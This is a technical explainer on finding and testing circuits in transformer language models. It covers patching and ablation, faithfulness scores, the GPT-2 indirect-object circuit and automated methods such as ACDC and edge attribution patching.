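# Functional Subnetworks in Transformer Language Models, and the Tools for Finding and Editing Them

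## How a transformer can be divided into parts, and what makes a part a circuit

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Given a stretch of text, it scores every entry in its vocabulary as a possible next piece of text. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it computes. It uses the same set of weights for everything it does, from making a verb agree with its subject to recalling that Tirana is the capital of Albania. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such a network arrives at its outputs by studying its internals. Much of this research is localisation, which means finding the part of the network that performs a particular function. A researcher who has found that part can study it separately, and can perhaps change it without changing the rest.

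A subnetwork is any subset of a model's weights, neurons, larger blocks or the connections between them, even one picked at random. A circuit is a subnetwork that interventions on the running model have shown to perform an identifiable function. Calling a subnetwork a circuit is therefore an empirical claim that can turn out to be false.

The term "circuit" comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that the weights between its neurons form algorithms a person can read. One neuron for cars, for instance, responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Circuit research also draws on network pruning, the practice of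 deleting weights or connections from a trained network while trying to keep its performance. Pruning methods were later adapted to find circuits. Edge Pruning, a 2024 method described by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, attaches a gate to every connection and learns which gates can close without harming performance on one task. Unlike a pruned network, which only has to work, a circuit is supposed to explain how the original network did the task.

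### From text to a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position up to and including that one. How well the query matches each key determines how much of that position's value the head moves to the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing its vector through a wide layer of neurons. Heads and MLP blocks are the model's components.

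All components communicate through the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each component reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. Leaving aside biases and normalisation, one layer does this:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{MLP}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, each $\Delta_h$ is the output of one head, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads have added their outputs. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, the raw scores for the possible next tokens.

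This equation only adds terms, so the input to the MLP block in layer 10 is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier component, and researchers can separate the terms of that sum. This lets them draw the model as a computational graph. If a component computes $f(a+b)$, the graph has an edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. A head in layer 2 thus has a direct edge to a head in layer 9. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, and treating the query, key and value of each head as separate destinations reproduces this count. Researchers can also intervene on a single edge by changing one term in the sum that one component receives, while every other component still gets the original term.

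### What to count as a part

Components are the coarsest unit in common use. Edges between components are finer, followed by individual neurons inside MLP blocks and then single weights. The number of units grows quickly at finer levels. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), with roughly two to four billion parameters, had between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

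Other units do not follow these divisions. A head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products. The query-key product determines where the head looks, and the output-value product determines what it moves. Researchers can study each product separately or split a matrix into smaller pieces. Another unit is the feature, an interpretable direction in activation space, which an auxiliary model such as a sparse autoencoder usually has to learn. The nodes in the original circuits of Olah and colleagues were features, so circuits made of whole attention heads are coarser, although they share the name.

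Neurons are not a natural choice of part, because a single neuron often represents several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and in one layer it spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at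 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but nonlinear steps can filter this out as long as few features are active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered it very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes theoretical work that is still mainly about how wide a layer must be for its features to be read back, and by which decoder.

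If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, so no one can keep or delete just one of them when isolating a circuit. Coarser units do not solve this problem. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task, but removing them damages other tasks about as much as the original one. They also found that circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but hardly recur across its examples.

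### Patching and ablation

Observing a component while the model runs can show that its activity correlates with a behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on the component, researchers change its activation (the value it outputs on a given input) and measure the downstream effects.

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts to test which components affect a model's answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupt prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupt prompt for reference. In a third run, also on the corrupt prompt, the experimenter overwrites one component's output with its stored clean value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component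 carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run for each component in turn shows which ones carry this information. The usual measure is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda prefer it to the probability of "Paris", partly because the probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

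The choice of corrupt prompt determines what such an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian traces how it represents the language. The experiment misses components that behave the same way on the original and corrupt prompts, such as any that only register that a place name should come next.

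Patching clean values into a corrupt run (denoising) tests which components are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupt values into a clean run (noising) tests which are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. Suppose a component C works only when both A and B supply the right value. Restoring A alone then has no effect because B is still corrupt, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B still supplies the right value. Denoising can also overstate the role of a late component. Its clean value already reflects all the computation upstream of it, so patching it may restore the whole behaviour even if the component contributes little itself.

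Ablation removes a part's contribution, and the question is what to put in its place.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. The trouble is that zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average over some reference set of inputs. It deletes what varies across that set and preserves what is constant. If the set consists of sentences with the same grammar and different names, the names go and the grammar stays.
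- Resample ablation substitutes the value from another input. When that input is the corrupt prompt, this is the same operation as noising.

Such a test involves more choices than this list suggests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six: the granularity of the graph; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; the direction of the patch; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it tabulates made the same six choices. These choices can change which circuit looks best.

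### Four things to ask of a circuit

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Whether a circuit passes this test depends on the kind of ablation, because replacing activations with corrupt or mean values still lets a good deal of ordinary information through the ablated parts. Chen and colleagues set a harder test, reserving the word "sheaf" for a subgraph that causally contributes to the task and can also perform it when everything else outputs zero.

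A circuit is necessary if ablating it alone destroys the behaviour. Removing a large enough piece of any network will reduce its performance somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types. They measure necessity as the accuracy lost beyond this random baseline, as a share of the full model's accuracy.

Completeness and minimality are less familiar. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains nothing else. Wang and colleagues, who were studying how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence, gave both a precise form. Write $M$ for the whole model and $y(C)$ for the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. Then $C$ is complete if, for every subset $K$ of $C$,

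$$|\,y(C \setminus K) - y(M \setminus K)\,|$$

is small. That is, the circuit and the model must respond alike to the same damage. And $C$ is minimal if for each node $v$ in it one can find a subset $K$ of the other nodes such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference, so that $|\,y(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - y(C \setminus K)\,|$ is large.

Their toy case shows why sufficiency alone is not enough. Suppose a model has two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which can do the task alone. $C_1$ is sufficient but not necessary, because the model can still use $C_2$ if $C_1$ is removed. It is also incomplete, because removing $K = C_1$ leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still does the task. The union of the two is complete. It is also minimal, since every node of $C_1$ matters once $C_2$ is removed, and vice versa. Completeness is hard to check because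 the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice researchers sample subsets and search for ones where the circuit and the model behave differently.

### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. It puts a number on sufficiency. The common form, which Hanna and colleagues used to compare tasks with different scales, is

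$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

The three quantities are the same measure, such as a logit difference, taken on three runs. For $y_{\text{circuit}}$, the model receives the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupt prompt. A circuit with all the edges therefore reproduces the clean run and gives $F = 1$, while one with no edges reproduces the corrupt run and gives $F = 0$. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85.

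The clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupt prompt is "The key on the cabinet", and $y$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column is an alternative score.

| Run | $y$ | $F$ | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, clean prompt | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full model, corrupt prompt | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Circuit A | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
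| Circuit B | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Circuit C | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Circuit D | −3.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Circuit A recovers 4.5 of the 5 points between the corrupt and clean runs, which meets the threshold. Circuit C has a positive score but still gives the wrong verb. Keeping circuit D is worse than keeping nothing, because the model then favours "is" more strongly than it does on the singular prompt. This can happen if the selection kept edges that push against the right answer and dropped those that push for it. The opposite selection gives an overshoot like circuit B's.

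Scores below zero and above 1 both occur in published work. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of −0.85 for a circuit in GPT-2, on the same variant of the indirect-object task used to find it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48, on a closely related score, for a circuit that handles one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence that invites a wrong first parse). Neither number makes sense if $F$ is read as the percentage of the mechanism found. *Query Circuits* (2025) proposes the bounded score in the table, which avoids this problem. It divides the circuit's distance from the full model, in either direction, by the clean–corrupt gap, then subtracts the result from 1 and replaces any negative value with zero. This score treats B's excess as an error, which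 seems right if the aim is to reproduce the model, but it doesn't show how far below zero D lies.

Conventions differ in other ways. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as a distance between circuit and model, so there a lower value is better. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) keeps $F$, leaves overshoots as they are, and sets beside it a score for necessity,

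$$N = \frac{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{ablated}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $y_{\text{ablated}}$ comes from corrupting the circuit and keeping the rest clean. For the model with two interchangeable subcircuits, $C_1$ would have an $F$ near 1 and an $N$ near 0, and the pair of numbers gives the redundancy away.

Averaging $F$ over prompts also needs care, because its denominator is the clean–corrupt gap. Suppose we test circuit A on a second pair of prompts for which the model's outputs barely differ, with $y_{\text{clean}} = 0.1$ and $y_{\text{corrupt}} = 0$, and the circuit gives 0.5. On that pair $F$ is 5. The average over the two pairs is 2.95, which suggests that the circuit greatly overshoots the model. Summing the numerators and denominators before dividing gives 5.0/5.1, or 0.98. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours summing first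 because the search algorithms also sum their edge scores over all the prompts. It treats the extreme values on small gaps as an artefact of the metric rather than a major defect in the circuit.

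## The GPT-2 circuit that picks the indirect object

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced by hand how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Circuit researchers still use it as a test case.

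They built their prompts from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") of 3.56. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, and much of the rest went to words other than the two names. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name next.

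One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later heads. Ordinary activation patching doesn't separate the two. If overwriting a head in layer 7 changes the logits, the head may have written to them directly, or it may have changed what a head in layer 9 did. Path patching changes what one head, the sender, passes to a chosen receiver, and blocks every route through another head. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of later heads.

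The method needs an original prompt and a second prompt without the repeated name, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and store all activations.
2. Do the same on the original prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values. The MLP blocks recompute. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
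4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in logit difference on the last run measures how much that one path matters. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Working back from the output

They began with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. They then used the queries of the first three heads as the receiver, found which earlier heads fed them, and repeated the step until they reached the names in the sentence. The table gives the result in the order the information flows. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

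| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it writes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
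| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", which raises its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | the reverse, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | one or both names | little, until the name-movers are gone |

The name-mover heads give "Mary" an average attention of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's output-value product and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads attend in the same way but write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the training loss when the model is wrong.

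The name-movers need something to make them choose "Mary" over "John", and the S-inhibition heads supply it. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from those four heads to the name-movers' queries, attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". The signal turned out to have two parts: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. They separated the two by taking the S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts in which one part, or both, pointed to the wrong name. The resulting logit difference was close to

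$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 if that part of the signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both parts inverted the measured difference was −3.16, and the model picked "John" about as firmly as it had picked "Mary".

The position of the first "John" comes from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads find the first "John" directly. Induction heads find it indirectly through "went", where a previous-token head has recorded that "John" came before. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. Here the circuit uses their output to locate the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

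### How the circuit did on its tests

With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. The ablation used averages from prompts with three different names, because averages over the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

Each head also passed the minimality test, though some only barely. With the other three induction heads already removed, taking out head 5.5 cuts the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. In the most favourable setting Wang and colleagues report, removing backup head 9.0 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the original 3.56.

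Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were a random subset or a whole class. But a greedy search, which added heads to the removed set one at a time to increase the difference between the two, found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and no one could identify what they had in common. So the 26 heads do not capture all the ways the model does the task or fails at it.

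A simpler circuit with about half the heads, and no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. It would have been the better circuit on faithfulness alone. Random removals showed that it was incomplete, though it did about as badly as the larger circuit under the greedy search. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds an even smaller set, of three heads in GPT-2 small, that looks sufficient by its own threshold.

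### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for missed name-movers. They ablated all three name-movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the answer, and the negative heads suppressed it less. They labelled eight of the newly active heads backup name-movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the originals. Two copy both names equally, and one favours the first "John".

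They suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the model's top prediction, also pushed it down less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout may still play some part in GPT-2, but models can compensate in this way without it.

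When later parts of a model compensate for an ablated head, the ablation can understate how much the head contributes. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and later parts add back 1.4 when we ablate it. The head's direct effect in the intact model is 2, but its total effect, the drop we see after ablation, is only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant. Compensation also makes a behaviour harder to disable, since removing the parts that normally produce it may leave most of it in place.

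It is tempting to picture the backup heads as spares that switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no switch exists. On their account the later part has been pushing against the earlier one all along, in proportion to its signal, and ablation merely releases the pressure. They write the later part's contribution as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

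where $\lambda$ is 1 when the earlier signal is intact, 0 when it is absent, and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. With a negative $\gamma_r$ the part acts as a counterweight. A spare that switched on would show a flat line and then a jump. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test follow the straight line, and all seven are counterweights. Most of their evidence comes from another task, true-or-false judgements in four larger models. There, lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the response at values in between fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91), though other smooth curves might have done so too. If they are right, "backup" is a misleading name for these heads. An ablation still understates what the ablated head was doing.

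### What the tracing cost and left out

Wang and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent, but their method shows that the slow part was human analysis. Testing 144 senders against one receiver on a few hundred prompts takes little compute, but after each round a person had to read attention patterns, guess what the new heads did, and design an experiment to test the guess. The S-inhibition heads alone required six specially built sets of prompts. Even though they studied only one kind of sentence in a small model, they ran short of time and skipped checks on the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads.

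The largest omission is the MLP blocks, which stayed switched on throughout. Ablating the first block reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any single later block does little, but ablating all the later blocks together brings the difference down to −1.1. The circuit that recovers 87% is therefore 26 heads plus every MLP block in the model. The account does not cover what those blocks do or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

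### The circuit on altered prompts

If the model works by ruling out repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object, and the model then ranked the subject above the indirect object 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated the subject instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The result confirms a prediction based on the circuit, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without it.

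Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on its own on prompts that repeat both names, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" just before John hands over the drink. Striking out repeated names leaves no name to output on these prompts. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the circuit's logit difference was 3.17 and the full model's was 1.23.

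The circuit did so well because of how the test ablates everything else. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit's only paths into the duplicate-token heads come from the second "John". On the new prompts, the ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit detects one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, and suppresses it. The full model detects both repetitions, and several of its heads divide their attention between them.

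Nainani and colleagues then traced new circuits for the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. These edges brought the circuits' logit differences down to 1.62 and 0.97, somewhat below the model's own. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads do generalise, but the original set of edges was wrong for these prompts, and no test on the original prompts could have shown this.

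The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's errors on ordinary prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected the prompts on which GPT-2 small prefers the subject to the indirect object, just under 1% of the total. Under mean ablation, the hand-traced circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name, so it solves the task in a way that avoids most of the model's mistakes.

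Zhang and colleagues recovered most of these errors by adding 63 heads at particular token positions. On fresh prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Adding random heads with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Part of the information missing from the original circuit came from the object in the sentence, which has no role in the original account. When they replaced the information from a word such as "bone" with that from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

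### Reuse in another task

Finding a circuit for one sentence pattern is more useful if the model uses the same parts for other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found the same kinds of heads in the larger GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the indirect-object task. They then traced the circuit for a task that looks little like it on the surface. The prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

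Of the 32 heads important for either task, 25 were important for both. The same heads detect the repeated word ("pencil" in the question), and largely the same mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, the colour task uses three other heads to direct the mover heads' attention, while the inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours and so don't help select the right one. GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

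Merullo and colleagues guessed that a proper inhibition signal would fix this. They forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. This intervention requires knowing the wrong answers in advance, so it can't repair a model in use, but it does test the account of how the heads interact. The mover heads, which the researchers had not altered directly, attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

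How far such reuse extends is an open question. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 small, a published circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that one should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

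## Automatic search for the connections a task uses

Wang and colleagues alternated between patching heads and working out what the patched heads did. A program can do the patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric; choosing how finely to divide the model; and patching repeatedly until only the parts that matter are left. It automates the third step, as do most later methods. The output is a list of edges, and a person still has to work out what those edges compute.

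### Testing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole computational graph and deletes edges by replacing their values with those from the corrupt prompt.

1. Run the model on the corrupt prompts and store all activations.
2. Start at the output node and take one of the edges that enter it.
3. Delete that edge provisionally and run the clean prompts through what remains.
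4. Make the deletion permanent if it changes the output very little. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. Go on to the next edge into the same node, then to the next node back, until the search reaches the input.

"Very little" means that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the subgraph before the deletion and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the subgraph after it. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. A larger threshold $\tau$ produces a smaller circuit.

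Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already traced by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On the indirect-object task, with $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

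The search did not return the negative name-movers. Conmy and colleagues recovered them at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained several heads absent from the hand-traced one. When they used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, the negative heads did not appear at any threshold, because these heads lower the logit difference and deleting them counts as an improvement. Some circuits found this way reached a logit difference above 15 on a task where the model scored about 4. KL divergence penalises a departure from the model in either direction, which is the main reason Conmy and colleagues recommend it.

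ACDC deletes edges one at a time, so the order can matter. If two edges are interchangeable, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit is incomplete. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one task. The threshold also applies to each deletion separately, so thousands of deletions that each do slightly less damage than $\tau$ can together produce a circuit that no longer behaves like the model.

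### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs roughly one forward pass per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these passes with an estimate based on the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric changes as an activation changes. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the attribution score is

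$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupt prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the clean prompt $s$. The first factor is the change patching would make to the edge, and the second is the metric's sensitivity to a small change in the input of $v$. Their product is the effect patching would have if the metric kept changing at the same rate as at the clean prompt.

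The whole search takes two forward passes and one backward pass:

1. Run the corrupt prompts and store each node's output.
2. Do the same with the clean prompts.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric to get the gradient at every node's input.
4. Compute the score for each edge, average it over the prompts, and keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

One backward pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry. A small change on any of those edges changes the sum by the same amount, so they all have the same gradient.

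EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the unmodified model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so every gradient there is zero too. The researcher has to supply a different metric, such as the logit difference.

EAP recovered hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its estimates of individual effects were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with the results of real patching in a four-layer model that completes the documentation strings of Python functions. The $R^2$ was only 0.27, and EAP tended to overestimate an edge's importance by about a factor of two. The worst errors they examined were on edges that begin at the embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to the input tokens. They suggest running EAP first to discard most edges and then ACDC on the rest. This combination recovered the documentation-string circuit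 better than EAP alone.

### Where the slope misleads

A metric can depend on an activation even when small changes to that activation don't affect it. Take $L(x) = \min(1, 2x)$, where the activation $x$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. The metric rises until $x$ reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Patching in the corrupt value lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the slope at $x = 1$ is 0, so EAP multiplies the change of −1 by 0 and gives the edge a score of 0.

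Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each input token contributes to a prediction. They average the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupt input and the clean one:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ now stand for the token embeddings of the two prompts. With five steps, the example has a slope of 2 at $x = 0.2$ and $0.4$, and of 0 at $0.6$, $0.8$ and $1$. The average is 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect.

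The table adds two more invented curves and shows the size of each score. The "two ends" column averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupt values, a simple baseline that Hanna and colleagues also tested.

| Metric | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps | Two ends | Real patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near the clean value: $\min(1, 2x)$ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Steep near the clean value: $\max(0, 2x-1)$ | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
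| Steep only from 1/3 to 2/3: slope 3 there, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

On the second curve, EAP doubles the true effect, the kind of overestimate Syed and colleagues observed. The third curve shows why the intermediate points are useful, though in practice they seem to matter less than one might expect. Hanna and colleagues found that the two-ends baseline did worse than EAP-IG on only one of six tasks. They use five steps and think three would probably be enough.

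The toy case makes EAP-IG look more reliable than it is in a real model. There, the method blends the embeddings of the two prompts and computes all later activations from the result. An edge's value need not move in a straight line from corrupt to clean, so taking more steps doesn't guarantee that the estimate will match the effect of patching. The KL divergence can serve as the metric, though, because blending moves it away from its minimum.

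### From scores to a faithful circuit

Taking the highest-scoring edges can leave some nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which makes them useless to the circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore start from the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This rules out nodes with no outgoing edges, but some may still lack incoming edges and must be removed.

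They compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP's weakness was clearest on subject–verb agreement. With 100 or 200 edges, nothing was left of its circuits after disconnected nodes were removed, and the circuits remained unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the circuit needed to work. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly. Its circuits were also more faithful than EAP's at matching capitals to countries, by at least 0.2 at every size. On the indirect-object task, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits from real patching scores soon passed 0.8. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two clearly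 differed.

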